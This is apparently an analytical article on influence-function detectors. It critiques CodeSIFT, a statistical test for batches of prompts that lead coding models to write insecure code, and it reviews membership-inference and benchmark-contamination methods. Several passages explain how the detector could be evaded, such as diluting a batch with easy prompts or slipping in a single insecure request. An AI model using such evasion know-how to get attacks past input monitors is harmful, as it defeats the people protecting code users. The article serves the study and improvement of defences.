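In the earlier two-parameter model, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, suppose the response gradients have variances v₁ and v₂ along the two directions. The trace is then v₁/10² + v₂/0.1², or 0.01v₁ + 100v₂. The same variance contributes 10,000 times as much to the trace in the second direction as in the first. With damping of 0.1, it still contributes about 2,550 times as much.

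A prompt can therefore score highly because the model is unsure what to write, or because its choices depend on parameters that the curvature data constrain only weakly. A prompt that leads to an insecure response may score highly for either reason, but so may a request for a poem or for code in an obscure language.

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) uses a similar trace to detect inputs unlike a network's training data. The trace is tr(F_zΣ), where Σ is proportional to a damped inverse of the curvature. It corresponds to average self-influence because it includes the inverse curvature once, while the squared shift includes it twice. In the two-parameter model without damping, this trace would weight the loose direction 100 times as heavily as the other, compared with 10,000 times for the squared shift.

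Evidence from image classifiers also links unfamiliar inputs to high curvature. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, for a network trained on CIFAR-100, the largest eigenvalue of the curvature was 2.2 times as high for somewhat unfamiliar images as for familiar ones, and 7.4 times as high for very unfamiliar ones. This supports the idea that F_z grows with novelty. But the unfamiliar images were harmless, and a coding assistant will get many unfamiliar requests from honest users.

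Both assumptions behind the trace formula may fail in practice. Quinzan and colleagues do not report the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9, and a single parameter controls the choice between that token and one alternative. The gradient's length is 0.1 when the model writes the likely token and 0.9 when it writes the other, so the root-mean-square length is 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the likely token, so the length is 0.1.

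The notation also doesn't specify whether the loss on a response is conditioned on the prompt. If it isn't, a response that reuses an odd function name from the prompt would have a high loss even though the model was only copying the name. The average gradient would then no longer be zero, and the score would partly measure how much of the response was copied from the prompt.

### Why longer responses score higher

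Quinzan and colleagues sum the loss over the response's tokens, so the response's gradient is the sum of the token gradients. When the response is sampled from the model, each token's gradient averages to zero given the tokens before it. The products of different tokens' gradients therefore average to zero, and the tokens' mean squared shifts add. If each of T tokens contributes s² to the mean squared shift, the root-mean-square shift is s√T.

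Quadrupling the length of a response doubles its root-mean-square shift. With s = 0.1, the shift is 1 for 100 tokens and 2 for 400. This is only a rough guide because real tokens don't contribute equally. A closing bracket, for example, is usually far more predictable than the name of a new function.

Averaging the loss over tokens, as in the RepT study, reverses the effect, because it divides the shift by T and leaves s/√T. The 400-token response would then have half the shift of the 100-token one. Similarly, *LESS* (2024) reports that instruction-tuning examples with longer completions had smaller gradients. Choosing training data by raw gradients favoured much shorter examples and gave a worse model than choosing by normalised gradients. *TAB-PO* (2026) describes the opposite bias, in which long completions dominate training without length normalisation because they have more tokens. In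 both cases, people or other programs may have written the texts, so the token gradients need not average to zero. A nonzero average adds a part to the summed gradient that grows in proportion to T, which makes the length effect of a summed loss even stronger.

Quinzan and colleagues report no adjustment for response length. They scale each gradient to a norm of 1 when they estimate the curvature, but not when they score a response. If malicious prompts led to responses 44% longer than benign ones, their scores would be about 20% higher even if the insecure code contributed nothing. The bias could also run the other way, because leaving out an authorization check makes a program dangerous but also shorter, which may lower its score. Dividing each shift by √T would remove the effect if all tokens contributed equally, while dividing by T would overcorrect.

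### Three constructed cases

Some invented responses show how length, novelty and confidence interact. Suppose each token is a choice between two options, controlled by its own parameter, with a curvature of 1 unless stated otherwise. If the model assigns probability p to the option it writes, the gradient has magnitude 1 − p. The weight ε is 1.

The long harmless program has 400 tokens, and at each one the model gives the most likely option a probability of 0.9. The short insecure line has 16 tokens. Fifteen are like those in the long program, but one names an obscure function that runs user input as code. At that token, the model's probability is evenly split, and the curvature is only 0.25.

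The insecure idiom also has 16 tokens. It builds a database query by pasting in user input, as many tutorials do. At every step, the model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.99. For comparison, the table includes a secure version of the same line, which the model writes with a probability of 0.9 per token.

| Response | Tokens | Root-mean-square shift | Score (average shift size) | Score divided by √T |
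|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long harmless program | 400 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.30 |
| Short insecure line | 16 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| Confident insecure idiom | 16 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Less confident secure line | 16 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.28 |

The harmless program scores more than twice as high as the short insecure line, even though the obscure function contributes 44 times as much to the squared shift as an ordinary token. Dividing each score by √T gives the insecure line the higher score. A defender could get a similar result by comparing only responses of about the same length.

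Correcting for length does not fix the confident idiom's low score. The score is a sixth of the secure line's, and most of it comes from responses that depart from the idiom. In about 85% of samples, the model writes its preferred option throughout, and the shift has a length of only 0.04. The other samples contain at least one unlikely token and have shifts of length about 1 or more. If some of these samples write the query securely, the safe answers produce most of the prompt's score.

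Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, identified the same factor of 1 − p as one reason influence methods fail to trace facts to their source. They fine-tuned models on invented facts and found that tokens stating the relevant fact often had almost no gradient because the model predicted them so well. To remove the factor, they computed gradients from the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)). They also kept only the highest-scoring tokens of each document. With gradient similarity, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100% in one test.

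Their method used a question about the fact as its target, but a detector based on shift size has no target. In the constructed cases, the log-odds gradient has a length of 1 at every token, whatever the model's confidence. The insecure idiom and the secure line would both score 4, the line with the obscure function would score 5.6, and the long harmless program would score 20.

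## A statistical test for contaminated batches of coding prompts

CodeSIFT, a detector by Quinzan and colleagues, tests whether a batch of incoming prompts has a higher average prompt influence score than a reference set of benign prompts. A difference too small to notice in one prompt can be clear in the average of fifty. But an alarm applies to the whole batch, so someone still has to find the bad prompts in it.

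### How CodeSIFT works

CodeSIFT first estimates the model's curvature, once per model, by computing the model's gradient on each of 100 random texts from The Stack v2, an open code collection. The estimate covers only the MLP layers, the networks that follow the attention layers, and CodeSIFT keeps only the smaller K-FAC factor for each weight matrix.

It also rescales every gradient to length 1 before computing the factors, so the diagonal entries of each factor always add up to 1. A layer where the loss curves sharply therefore gets the same total curvature as one where the loss is nearly flat, and the factors show only which directions within a layer have more curvature than others.

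Damping matters a lot with so few texts. A factor with h directions has an average curvature of 1/h, and the paper's formula adds γ/h to every direction. If γ is 0.001, a gradient in a direction not represented in any of the 100 texts produces a shift about 1,000 times as long as the same gradient in an average direction. If γ is 0.1, the shift is only 11 times as long. The paper lists a relative damping of 0.1 and a minimum of 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the model, but no formula for combining them, so readers would have to guess how strongly CodeSIFT magnifies the shift from unfamiliar code.

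CodeSIFT then computes the score of every prompt in the batch and the reference set, using 25 sampled responses for each. It compares the two sets with Welch's t-test:

t = (m_B − m_R) / √(s_B²/n_B + s_R²/n_R).

Here m is the average score, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of prompts, while B denotes the batch and R the reference set. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. Welch's version of the t-test allows the two sets to differ in spread, which suits a batch that may mix benign and malicious prompts. CodeSIFT raises an alarm if the p-value, the probability of a t at least this large when the true averages are equal, is below a threshold α of 0.01. Because the test is one-sided, unusually low scores never raise an alarm.

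The weight ε multiplies both the difference in averages and the standard error, so it cancels. Any other constant factor cancels too, and Quinzan and colleagues use this to defend their rough approximation of the curvature. They acknowledge that an error that is larger for malicious prompts than for benign ones would not cancel.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that benign prompts' scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, malicious prompts' scores average 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the reference set has 200 prompts.

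A batch of 50 prompts with 10 malicious ones has an expected average of 1.06. The variance across its prompts is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.3² for the spread within the two groups, plus 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3² for the gap between them, or 0.0644. The standard error is √(0.0644/50 + 0.2²/200) = 0.0386, and t is 0.06/0.0386, or about 1.6. An alarm at α = 0.01 requires a t of about 2.4, so a typical batch of this kind does not trigger it.

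| Batch size | Malicious | Average score | Typical t | t needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 1.06 | 1.6 | 2.4 | About 20% |
| 50 | 50% | 1.15 | 3.4 | 2.4 | About 85% |
| 200 | 20% | 1.06 | 2.6 | 2.3 | About 60% |

If the scores follow bell curves, a random malicious prompt outscores a random benign one about 80% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.80. For whole batches, the AUROC is the probability that a contaminated batch has a higher t than a clean one. It is about 0.86, 0.99 and 0.97 for the three rows. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the test detects most contaminated batches, since in the first row it misses four out of five despite an AUROC of 0.86. Quinzan and colleagues report AUROCs and false positive rates, but not the share of contaminated batches that the test detects at a threshold of 0.01.

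The size of the reference set limits how much larger batches help. If 5% of the prompts are malicious, the average rises to only 1.015. Even with an unlimited batch, the uncertainty in the reference average is 0.2/√200, or 0.014, so a typical t is about 1.1. Detecting so little contamination requires more benign prompts for comparison. A single malicious prompt in a batch of 50 raises the average by 0.006, about a fifth of the standard error for a batch that size, so an attacker who needs only one insecure function would probably go undetected.

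### The prompts and the results

Quinzan and colleagues wrote 800 Python records by hand, 400 malicious and 400 benign. Each record has an instruction and an unfinished program, with a comment marking the gap for the model to fill. The instruction in a malicious record describes the task in a way that leads to a weakness in the code, without naming the weakness. The researchers generated code from these records with several models and confirmed that the intended weaknesses appeared.

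The records cover two domains, with 200 malicious and 200 benign records in each. AuthSec deals with logins, permissions and user sessions. Its malicious records include 23 that expose passwords or other secrets and 22 that leave out checks on who may see or change data. InfraCloud deals with servers, networks and cloud services. Its weaknesses include leaks of internal information and requests that an attacker tricks a server into sending. The researchers used the same domains and the same cycle of comment markers for malicious and benign records, and left the task names out of the model's input, so that these details wouldn't reveal which records were malicious.

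They tested three open-weight coding models described in 2024 papers: Granite-3B-Code-Instruct, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Their main experiment varied the injection rate, the fraction of prompts in the batch that are malicious. On AuthSec, the AUROC was roughly 0.6 to 0.85 at the lowest rate, depending on the model, and close to 1 once 40% to 50% of the prompts were malicious. On InfraCloud, the AUROC rose more slowly and peaked between 0.88 and 0.98.

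The best results therefore apply to batches in which nearly half the prompts are attacks. Such a high share is plausible if all the requests in a batch come from one hostile account, but much less plausible if they come from many users.

Larger batches also helped. On AuthSec, 20 to 30 prompts were enough for an AUROC near the maximum, while small batches from InfraCloud were the hardest case. The number of responses per prompt made almost no difference, and five worked about as well as 25. This makes sense if most of the variation is between prompts. Suppose the scores of single responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the prompts' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.196. The prompts' measured averages then have a standard deviation of 0.20 with 25 responses per prompt and 0.215 with five. With five, a batch of 50 prompts would need 250 responses instead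 of 1,250.

### The static analysers

The researchers compared CodeSIFT with three programs that look for known weaknesses in the generated code. Bandit searches Python for common mistakes such as weak encryption and passwords written into the program. Semgrep matches code against published rules, in this case for web applications. The third program, which the researchers wrote, follows data from a web request to dangerous operations such as database commands. Each program either flags a response or doesn't, and the researchers applied the same t-test to the average flags.

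In the main text, Bandit's AUROC is about 0.76 to 1.0 on DeepSeek-Coder, close to CodeSIFT's, and near chance on the other two models. An appendix describes Bandit's AUROC as largely flat at 0.5 to 0.6 and makes no exception for DeepSeek-Coder, which is hard to reconcile with the main text. If the main text is right, Bandit, a free program that needs no access to the model's parameters, did about as well as CodeSIFT on one of the three models, though a defender could not have known in advance which one.

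Semgrep and the data-flow program often had AUROCs below 0.5, and in some settings close to zero. An AUROC near zero means that benign batches almost always had more flags than contaminated ones, so reversing the direction of the test would have separated the batches almost perfectly. A defender would have no reason to reverse it, but the result shows that simple pattern matching can detect differences between code from the two pools. One possible cause is that the benign pool includes small web endpoints written with Flask, a Python library. The data-flow program starts only from Flask requests, and Semgrep's rules also covered Flask. Whatever the cause, CodeSIFT may also be responding to a difference between the pools that has little to do with security.

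Bandit and Semgrep were also easy to beat, so an advantage over them is a modest achievement. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran both tools on 163 Python programs that language models had written for security-sensitive tasks. Bandit flagged 5 and Semgrep flagged 14, while Blain and Noiseux's own tool flagged 82. They founded the company behind that tool, and some of its findings come from pattern matching without a formal proof, so 82 may be too high.

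### Is insecure code unusual?

CodeSIFT's premise that insecure code is untypical of the training data is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Quinzan and colleagues cite to motivate the detector. Their figure of roughly 40% vulnerable completions comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, in which Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave GitHub Copilot 89 unfinished programs and collected 1,689 completions. They chose security-sensitive tasks, so 40% is not the rate for ordinary programming, but it shows that insecure answers are common when a task allows them. For one task, listing the contents of a folder that the user names, all 21 valid completions were vulnerable.

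Copilot also gave each completion a confidence score based on the probabilities of its tokens. In the main set of 54 tasks, the highest-scoring completion was vulnerable in 24 (44%), the same share as among all completions. Copilot's confidence scores were thus no lower for insecure code, and responses to which a model assigns high probability tend to have low influence scores.

Later studies differ in their models, tasks and definitions. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a replication that found fewer insecure suggestions than before. Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 500 ordinary requests on security-critical subjects. Veracode, which publishes the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), has tested more than 100 models over four years. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a survey by Schreiber and Tippe of files attributed to AI tools in public GitHub repositories.

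| Source of the figure | Code examined | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot, tasks chosen for risk | About 40% |
| Replication cited by *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* | AI suggestions, 2023 | 27%, down from 37% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Seven models, security-critical tasks | 56% |
| Veracode | More than 100 models, security tests | 44% |
| Survey cited by *Securing AI-Generated Code* | 7,703 public files | 12% |

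The lower figure for public files is probably closer to everyday code, although it counts only weaknesses that a scanner could detect, and people may have fixed others before publishing. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), real attacks in the benchmark BaxBench succeeded against around half of the AI-written web applications that functioned correctly. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe that it was secure.

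Blain and Noiseux used a temperature of zero, so their results bear most directly on the premise. Their tool found weaknesses in 44% of responses about passwords and logins and 56% of those that handled user input. In these cases the insecure code came from the model's most likely token at each step, as did the confident database query in the constructed cases, which had a very low score.

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) searched the most heavily cleaned version of The Stack v2 for files that a programmer had later changed to fix a publicly catalogued vulnerability. They found 19,944 among about 87 million, or one in 4,400. By this measure vulnerable code is rare, and a random sample of 100 files would probably contain none. But this count is too low, because it includes a file only if the programmer's note on the change gave the vulnerability's catalogue number, and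 most insecure code never receives one.

The premise is more plausible for rare attacks than for common mistakes. A model has probably seen many programs that paste user input into a database query, but few that mishandle requests passing between two servers. CodeSIFT nevertheless did worse on InfraCloud, even though that domain has more of the rare attacks and so might be expected to be easier. Quinzan and colleagues attribute this to InfraCloud's wider range of weaknesses. Benign infrastructure code may also have higher or more variable scores, which would make contaminated batches harder to distinguish.

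Some of the prompts labelled benign ask for password hashing, token checks and cookie settings, where models often write insecure code. The researchers describe checking that the malicious prompts produced weaknesses, but they describe no similar check on the benign ones. If many benign responses are also vulnerable, CodeSIFT may be separating two styles of prompt more than secure from insecure code.

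### What the false positive rate can show

On clean batches, the false-alarm rate closely followed the chosen α, from 0.01 to 0.09, for all three models and both domains. Quinzan and colleagues take this, and the consistent results across models, as evidence that their approximations don't favour one label over the other.

The false positive rate can't provide that evidence, because it comes from comparing benign prompts with other benign prompts from the same pool. A bias that affects only malicious prompts wouldn't change it. If both sets come at random from one pool and aren't too small, Welch's test has about the right false positive rate for almost any score, and this would hold even if CodeSIFT replaced the influence score with the number of letters in the prompt.

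The agreement between the three models is better evidence, but they all received the same prompts. If the malicious tasks call for longer programs, all three models will write longer responses and get higher scores. The score grows roughly with the square root of length, so the malicious responses would have to be about 69% longer for length alone to raise the average score from 1.0 to 1.3, the increase in the worked example. A smaller difference in length could still account for part of the gap.

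The finding that five responses are enough doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because any stable property of a prompt, including the typical length of its answer, would give the same result.

### Comparisons that would help

The simplest check is to repeat the test with response length as the score, and then with the loss. Both require almost no extra computation, because the software has already generated the responses and computed their probabilities. If length did as well as the influence score, there would be little reason to compute gradients. A third comparison, using only the norm of the gradient, would show whether a curvature estimate from only 100 texts adds anything. The paper doesn't report any of these comparisons.

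The paper also does not report a test based on the text of the prompts. The malicious and benign pools cover the same broad domains but different subjects within them. Malicious InfraCloud prompts involve cache poisoning and container escapes, while the benign ones involve logging, file handling and web requests. The benign pool also includes plain parsing and data-handling tasks, which have no obvious malicious counterpart. A program that measured how much each prompt's wording differed from the reference set might separate the pools, and like CodeSIFT it would need no knowledge of the attack.

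Explicit wording can be a strong clue. In *Compared to What?* (2026), a benchmark for code that sets up servers and cloud services, a rule-based text classifier flagged 52 of 100 security scenarios as direct requests for an insecure configuration. An outside audit using different rules flagged 49. Quinzan and colleagues' malicious prompts are less direct, so simple rules may do worse on them, but how much worse would need to be tested.

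Another language model could also judge the prompts. *SecPI* (2026) includes instructions for such a review, asking a model to list the weaknesses that might arise from a coding task and to be conservative about doubtful cases. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to review vulnerable code that the same models had written, the models recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases (79%). However, they reviewed only vulnerable code, so the test did not measure false positives, and a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

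Using matched prompts would also help. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) used pairs of prompts that were identical except for one added section asking for secure code. For CodeSIFT, researchers could take one unfinished program and write two instructions of equal length, only one of which leads to code without a security check. The subject would then be the same in both pools, so any remaining difference in scores would be much stronger evidence that CodeSIFT responds to the insecurity.

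### Ordinary changes in traffic

CodeSIFT tests whether two averages differ, which can happen because of many harmless changes. Suppose a team starts asking for slightly larger programs and the responses become 12% longer. The scores then rise by about 6%, to an average of 1.06. With 200 prompts in the batch and 200 in the reference set, t is about 2.9. This is higher than the 2.6 for a batch of the same size with 20% malicious prompts, because the contaminated batch's scores vary more, which increases the standard error. A new programming language or an unfamiliar library could have a similar effect.

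Larger samples make this problem worse, although an operator needs them to detect light contamination. With 10,000 prompts in each set, a harmless rise of 2% gives a t of about 7.

The t-test also assumes that the prompts in a batch are independent. Quinzan and colleagues drew their prompts from a pool of separate tasks, but fifty requests from one programmer may all concern the same project. If every pair of scores in a batch has a correlation of 0.1, the false alarm rate in the worked example rises from 1% to about 15%, and calibration on separate tasks can't reveal the increase.

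Even a true false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high for a busy service. If the service tests 1,000 batches a day and 20% of the prompts in one batch are malicious, it can expect about ten false alarms a day and has a one-in-five chance of catching the contaminated batch. Only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The operator could reduce false alarms with a stricter threshold, but would then miss more attacks.

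An attacker who controls much of a batch can also lower its average by adding very easy prompts. In the worked example, ten malicious prompts with an average score of 1.3 and ten very easy ones with an average of 0.7 leave the batch average at 1.0. Requests for one-line functions might be easy enough to have this effect.

Operators could reduce some of these problems by choosing reference prompts that resemble the batch in language, subject and response length. They could also estimate the false alarm rate from past batches of real traffic instead of relying on the t-test's formula. Both measures require traffic that the operators trust to be benign. If attackers had already contaminated it, the reference average would be too high and the test would miss more attacks.

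### Limits and replication

Quinzan and colleagues acknowledge that CodeSIFT can't identify the malicious prompts within a batch, and they propose identifying them as the next step. In the worked example, where 10 of the 50 prompts are malicious, an analyst who inspected the ten highest-scoring prompts would still find about six malicious ones, compared with two in a random ten.

They also acknowledge that they tested only Python and models of up to seven billion parameters, but note that Grosse and colleagues computed influence functions for a model with 52 billion parameters. That is good reason to think the calculation is possible for larger models, but malicious prompts might not still have higher scores. A larger model may write common insecure code with more confidence, which would lower the scores. CodeSIFT also needs the model's parameters, so customers of a closed commercial model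 can't run it themselves.

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of CodeSIFT, so all the evidence for it comes from one set of prompts written by the test's designers.

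## Leaked test questions and membership in the training data

CodeSIFT treats a long parameter shift as a warning sign, but a test question that the model has memorised usually produces a short one. An investigator can compute the self-influence of each test question, but may then mistake an easy question for a leaked one. Looking instead for training documents that strongly influence the model's answer can lead the investigator to mistake a relevant document for one the model has seen.

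### Why the signal reverses

Suppose a test question has a one-word answer, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of that word. The other training data constrain this parameter only weakly, with a curvature of 0.0017, around a value that gives the right word a probability of 0.2. If the question leaks into the training data, training raises the probability to 0.99. The question's gradient then has a length of only 0.01. The question adds 0.0099 to the curvature, so its self-influence is 0.01²/0.0116, or about 0.009.

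That is also the formula's estimate of how much the loss on the question would rise if the developer removed the question and retrained. The loss would actually rise from 0.01 to 1.61, about 185 times the estimated increase. The formula extrapolates from the final parameters, where the loss on the question is nearly flat, but retraining would move the parameter far outside that region.

An equally hard question that never leaked has a gradient of length 0.8 and adds no curvature, so its self-influence is about 380. It had no effect on the model, because it was never in the training data. As with well-learned poisons, the leaked question changed the model more but has the lower score. Damping of 0.01 reduces the unseen question's score to about 55, but the leaked question's score is still thousands of times lower.

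Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, observed a similar decline in a language model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for seven epochs on book excerpts that they treated as new to the model and measured the average size of the parameter updates. The updates shrank throughout training, with most of the decline in the first two epochs. The texts stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the decline, but a falling learning rate would also shrink the updates.

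### Self-influence as a membership test

A membership test uses a trained model to decide whether an example was in its training data. Cohen and Giryes (2022) used self-influence to test membership for image classifiers in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*. The scores of training images lay in a narrow band around zero, while unseen images could have extreme scores. Their test counts an image as a member if the classifier labels it correctly and its score falls between two limits, which they set using images whose membership they already knew.

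For a classifier trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the test correctly identified 99.9% of members and 90% of non-members. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it identified every member but wrongly counted 45% of non-members as training data, probably because many of those images were easy to classify. A test that used only the classifier's outputs did slightly better on CIFAR-10. These classifiers trained for up to 400 epochs, while a language model usually trains on each pretraining text far fewer times.

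In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) compared self-influence with loss on three datasets, using small models. Both measures had AUCs of 0.531, 0.500 and 0.507, so self-influence did no better than loss, and neither was much better than chance. This can happen in the example of the one-word answer, where the loss and gradient both depend only on p. If the curvature is the same for every question, both measures rank the questions in the same order and so have the same AUC.

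Suri and colleagues also derived an optimal membership score for models trained by stochastic gradient descent, assuming among other things that the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum. Let s be the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient, and r the inverse Hessian times the average gradient of the other training data. Apart from a term for the loss and small terms for weight decay, the score is

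−(‖s‖²/n + 2sᵀr)/λ,

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the learning rate. The first term is the squared shift size, and by itself a longer shift counts against membership.

The second term matters because it makes the bracket's sign depend on whether the example was in the training data. If it was, the other examples' gradients must cancel its gradient at the minimum, so r = −s/n and the bracket equals −‖s‖²/n. If it was not, the other gradients sum to zero without it, so r = 0 and the bracket equals +‖s‖²/n. The shift size therefore determines the strength of the signal, and the other training data determine its sign. In one of Suri and colleagues' tests, the first term alone had an AUC of 0.591, the second 0.704, and the two together 0.779. If the model has memorised the example almost perfectly, s is usually close to zero, and so are both terms.

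The full test had AUCs of 0.703, 0.542 and 0.594 on the three datasets where self-influence had barely beaten chance. But it requires the gradients of all the other training examples, so a developer could use it to audit their own model but an outsider usually couldn't. Suri and colleagues report that the test does much worse without those gradients.

For language models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed a detector that attaches an untrained LoRA adapter and computes its gradients for each text. It summarises their size, position and concentration, and a small classifier learns to separate texts known to be in the training data from texts known not to be. Members tended to have smaller, more concentrated gradients. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-7B:

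| Test texts | Average loss | Gradient detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (WikiMIA) | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Books (BookMIA) | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Code (GitHub) | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The code and web pages come from MIMIR, a harder benchmark whose members and non-members have similar distributions. The high scores on Wikipedia and books may therefore partly reflect other differences between members and non-members. When the researchers trained the classifier on scientific papers and tested it on Wikipedia, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.66. They acknowledge that differences in difficulty and in how often the model saw each text interfere with detection. Their detector also leaves out the curvature, so its results are only indirect evidence about influence functions.

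### Tests based on loss

The simplest loss test counts a text as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is low. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a better version, which subtracts a reference model's loss on the same text. If the reference model has not seen the text, this partly corrects for the text's difficulty, because an easy text has a low loss under both models.

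*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces EZ-MIA, a membership inference test for fine-tuned models. The test uses tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, the correct token should still have a higher probability than it had in the original model. Tokens that both models predict correctly provide little evidence of membership.

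| Test | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Token probabilities | A threshold |
| Loss minus reference loss | Token probabilities | A threshold and a reference model |
| EZ-MIA | Token probabilities | The original model or a similar one |
| Self-influence (Cohen and Giryes) | Weights | Data for the curvature, known members and non-members |
| Optimal score (Suri and colleagues) | Weights | The other training data and the training settings |
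| Gradient detector (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Weights | Known members and non-members |

It can be hard to find texts that are known to be in the training data when developers keep that data secret. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), which uses gradient lengths as features, assumes that investigators have 10,000 training sequences and 10,000 unseen ones. It argues that they can often guess enough training texts, since many models train on Wikipedia.

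Gradient tests need more access and computation than loss tests, so they should have to outperform a loss test that uses a reference model. In Suri and colleagues' experiments, a loss test with 127 reference models had AUCs of 0.644, 0.568 and 0.578 on three datasets. It did better than their own test on one dataset and worse on the other two. Training that many reference models would be impractical for a large language model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not compare their detector with a loss test that used a separate reference model.

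### Tracing test questions to training documents

Researchers often look for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. If accuracy drops after the cutoff, they suspect that earlier questions leaked. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) asked whether this drop depends on how people construct the questions.

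Researchers used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published between May 2023 and June 2025. Eight models answered them, and their accuracy was an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoff than on questions from earlier papers. The researchers then blanked out terms in papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in. On these questions, accuracy was lower after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three older models and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three newer ones. The newer models answered about 2,000 questions, and if half came from each side of the cutoff, chance alone would typically change this difference by about two points.

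Rewriting existing questions had a similar effect. The drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, largely disappeared after a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions. But rewording questions about news events reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop only from 7.6 to 5.0 points.

To explain the difference, Zhang, Dev and colleagues used influence functions on OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data are public. They chose 40 papers from those data and wrote a fill-in question and a multi-step question about each. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by

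−∇f(θ)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ),

where f is the log-probability of the answer given the question. This is the damped form of signed influence, with λ as the damping and an EK-FAC estimate of the Gauss-Newton matrix G. A positive score means that more weight on the document would make the answer more likely.

| Rank of the source paper | Fill-in questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
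| In the top three | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The researchers interpret the results for fill-in questions as evidence of clear recall from the training data. But the model had trained on the source paper in every case, so the two columns don't differ in exposure. A low rank is therefore poor evidence that a document was absent from training.

A high rank doesn't prove exposure, because the formula also scores documents the model has never seen. A fill-in question repeats most of a paper's abstract, so the question and the abstract may have similar gradients even if the paper is new to the model, and a keyword search might find the paper just as well. A useful control would add 40 papers published after the cutoff to the candidates. If these also ranked first for their own fill-in questions about 31 times, the ranking would reflect shared text rather than memory. *Test of Time*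 does not include this control.

The influence scores still add to the accuracy comparison by identifying a document that an investigator can read. A drop in accuracy shows only that models did worse on one group of questions than on another. The scores also suggest why rewording might hide contamination, since they link multi-step questions less strongly to their source. But the accuracy tests didn't include OLMo, so we can't tell whether this explains their results.

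### Separating exposure from difficulty

Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have risen after the cutoff because later papers produced easier questions. Difficulty can also mislead a test based on loss or self-influence. In this invented example, two models have the same training except that one also trained on a leaked question:

| Question | Probability of right answer, clean model | Probability, leaked model | Loss, leaked model | Gradient length, leaked model | Fall in loss due to the leak |
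|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised question | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.60 |
| Paraphrase of it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 1.39 |
| New, equally hard | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 | 0 |
| New, easy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the model trained on leaked test questions, the memorised question and the easy new one have the same loss and gradient. Comparing each question's loss in this model with its loss in the clean model separates them, because only the memorised question has a higher loss in the clean model.

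The paraphrase was never in the training data, but the leak made it much easier for the model. A test for exact membership should therefore report it as absent, even though a test for inflated benchmark scores should flag it. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) also cites evidence that training on reworded questions is enough to raise a model's score on the originals. Some researchers therefore count close variants as members, but Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues showed in *What Really is a Member?* (2025) that an attacker can still make tests that do so fail by poisoning the training data.

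If both the question and its paraphrase leaked, removing only one might have little effect, as with groups of similar poisons. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this by training GPT-Neo 1.3B 1,000 times on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some answers appeared in five versions that differed by a word or two. Including one of these versions in training lowered the loss on it by 0.50 on average, compared with 1.41 for an answer with no near-copies. Yet when near-copies existed, the answers the model generated were about five times as close to the training text by a standard measure of overlap.

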